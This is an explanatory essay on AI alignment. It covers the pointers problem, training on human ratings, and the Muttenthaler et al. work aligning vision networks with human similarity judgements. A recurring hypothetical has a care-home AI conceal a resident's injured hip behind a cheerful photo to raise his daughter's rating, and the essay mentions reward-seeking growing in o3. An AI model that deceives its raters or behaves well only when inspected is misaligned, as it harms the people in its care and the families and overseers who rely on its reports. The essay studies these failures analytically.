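This is hard because the rater never observes the outcome directly. Let U be how good an outcome really is by her own values, and let o be what she sees of it. If she is honest and reasons well, her rating is her best estimate of U:

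R = E[U | o]

An AI trained on a person's ratings can raise them by improving the outcome or by changing what the person sees. In *The Pointers Problem*, an AI shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. They give low ranks to worlds where the news shows mass graves, but they don't notice killings that the pictures leave out. The AI concludes that people want mass killings kept out of the news. In general, according to *the pointers problem distilled*, training on ratings alone produces an AI that treats suffering as acceptable if nobody can see it.

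Suppose the AI at the care home also writes a weekly report to each resident's family and learns from their ratings. In most weeks nothing goes wrong, and good care and high ratings go together. Then one week Mr Lindqvist falls and bruises his hip. The table scores the AI's two options out of ten.

| What the AI does | How well Mr Lindqvist fares | His daughter's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Calls a doctor and reports the fall | 8 | 4 |
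| Says nothing and sends a photograph from Monday's bingo | 3 | 9 |

When a resident falls and hurts his hip, an AI that cares about the residents calls the doctor. An AI that cares about ratings instead sends his daughter a photograph in which he isn't limping, and training on ratings rewards it for doing so. This second AI has the concept of pain. It needs to know that his hip hurts and that his daughter would mind to choose that photograph, so a more accurate concept of pain would make it better at hiding the fall.

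Wentworth considers asking people to rank the AI's actions instead of pictures of the results. This would work if people could foresee all the consequences, but they can't. They may not even have the concepts to understand some actions, just as a medieval farmer would not have had the concepts to understand genetic engineering.

An AI that learns from what people do, instead of from their ratings, faces a different problem. People care about much more than their actions can show, so the AI has to predict the rest from a limited sample. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx calls this the *value generalization problem*. The daughter may care about residents on another floor whom she will never meet, but if none of her choices affects them, her behaviour gives no evidence of it.

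Developers might avoid relying on ratings by changing the network directly. Wentworth mentions a proposal called "retargeting the search", in which developers would find the part of a network that holds its current goal and replace that goal with the concept they intend. They could do this only if the network had a distinct goal and a good enough version of the concept, and if they could find both.

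### Teaching networks which things are alike

Developers can also try to make a network's concepts more like people's before they attach any motivation to them. The best-tested method is to train networks on people's judgements of similarity. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, use pictures of a fox, a starfish and a cat to show how models' judgements can differ from people's. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision models pick the cat, because the models give more weight to superficial features such as background colour and texture.

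Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, trained networks to make such choices more as people do. Let S be a network's similarity score for two images, computed by multiplying matching entries of their activity patterns and adding up the products. The probability that it treats the fox and the cat as the closest pair is

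P(fox, cat) = e<sup>S(fox, cat)</sup> / (e<sup>S(fox, cat)</sup> + e<sup>S(fox, starfish)</sup> + e<sup>S(cat, starfish)</sup>)

If the three scores are 1, 2 and 0, the network pairs the fox with the cat 24 per cent of the time and with the starfish 67 per cent. Training adjusts the activity patterns so that these probabilities move towards people's.

The researchers had 4.7 million human choices of the odd one out among three images, but these covered only 1,854 images. A large network trained directly on so few would memorise them and lose much of what it had already learned, so the researchers froze a pretrained network and trained a small addition to it. The resulting "teacher" made the same choice as people 61.7 per cent of the time. Because people disagree, the highest possible score was about 67 per cent. The researchers then used the teacher to judge ten million sets of three from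 more than a million other photographs, and trained several other networks to match its judgements.

The networks improved most on sets of three things from broadly different categories, where guessing would be right a third of the time. Training raised their agreement with the majority of people on these sets from 36 to 57 per cent of cases to between 66 and 69 per cent, which is more often than people agreed with one another (62 per cent). One network represented lizards much like plants and fruits of similar colour or texture before the training, and more like other animals afterwards. The networks also became better at learning a new category from a single picture in 32 of 40 comparisons.

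All these networks were vision transformers, and retraining did not change their architecture. The architecture therefore allowed a human-like grouping, even though the original training had not produced one. Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested networks trained on photographs chosen to reflect what matters in people's surroundings, and these networks matched human judgements poorly. Two Gemini models from 2025, which had learned from text as well as pictures, did about as well as, or slightly better than, the better vision networks, but much worse than the retrained ones.

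The method ignores context, but people may group a knife with a fork at dinner and with a gun in a courtroom. It also relies on human judgements, which differ between people and cultures and are sometimes mistaken. The researchers think a similar method might help language models. For example, people could judge which of three acts is the odd one out: throwing stones at a dog, mocking a child until she cries, or setting a dog's broken leg. Their judgements might improve a model's concept of cruelty, but they wouldn't directly change its motives.

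### Changing the design, the data or the objective

The main benefit of a more brain-like architecture may be that a network can learn from fewer examples. It would probably do less for the network's concepts, because as vision networks get larger, their similarity to the brain levels off and the differences between designs shrink. For values, copying only the cortex would leave out the innate circuits that Byrnes thinks steer it. Nobody has shown that an artificial version of these circuits produces compassion.

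Changing the training data can change both the concepts and the values a network learns, provided the examples distinguish the intended rule from similar ones. At the care home, a few weeks like Mr Lindqvist's could do this if the label came from a doctor who had examined him rather than from his daughter's rating.

The objective affects values most directly. Suppose the care home sends a doctor to examine a randomly chosen fraction q of the residents every week, and the AI loses 50 points for each injury it concealed that the doctor finds. Reporting Mr Lindqvist's fall earns 4 points and sending the photograph earns 9 − 50q on average, so reporting scores higher if q is above 0.1, which means examining more than one resident in ten each week.

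These inspections improve the AI's conduct but don't determine what it has learned to care about. The AI would now report the fall whether it had learned "look after the residents" or "don't get caught". Once it learns that the doctor is on holiday, only the first would still give it a reason to report.

| Change | What it could do to concepts | What it could do to values | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
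| More brain-like design | Make some easier to learn from few examples | Possibly a lot, if it includes social motivation | Tests on vision, none on values |
| Human similarity judgements | Bring groupings closer to people's | Little directly, though a clearer concept may be easier to aim at | Large gains in vision networks |
| Different data | Decide between concepts that ordinary examples confuse | Favour one motive over another, if the examples concern conduct | Grammar experiments, and o3's response to invented documents |
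| Different objective | Make some distinctions more useful | Strengthen whatever earns reward | The growth of reward-seeking in o3 |

### What each approach has going for it

Some researchers, including Byrnes, want to copy the mechanisms of human social motivation. Their approach has a working example, because humans are the only known general learners that reliably come to care about one another. But the circuits behind compassion are the most speculative part of the theory, and copying them might fail in a network that represents its own states separately from other people's. Architecture could therefore matter more for this approach than for the others.

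Researchers who use human data to teach AI systems values have the best evidence about what concepts a network can learn. The tendencies a model acquires in pretraining may also affect what it learns from rewards. The difficulty with this approach is that a capable system may learn to influence what its raters believe.

During heavy reinforcement learning, o3's tendency to follow its grader grew greatly, which supports the view that the objective dominates under such training. But this doesn't show that the same would happen to a model that began with a strong concern for people and rarely earned reward by deceiving them.

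The last two positions make different predictions about a model that starts with such a concern and then goes through long reinforcement learning on varied tasks. If the starting tendencies matter most, the AI at the care home should still call the doctor when nobody is checking. If the training objective matters most, it should call the doctor only as long as doing so has been rewarded.
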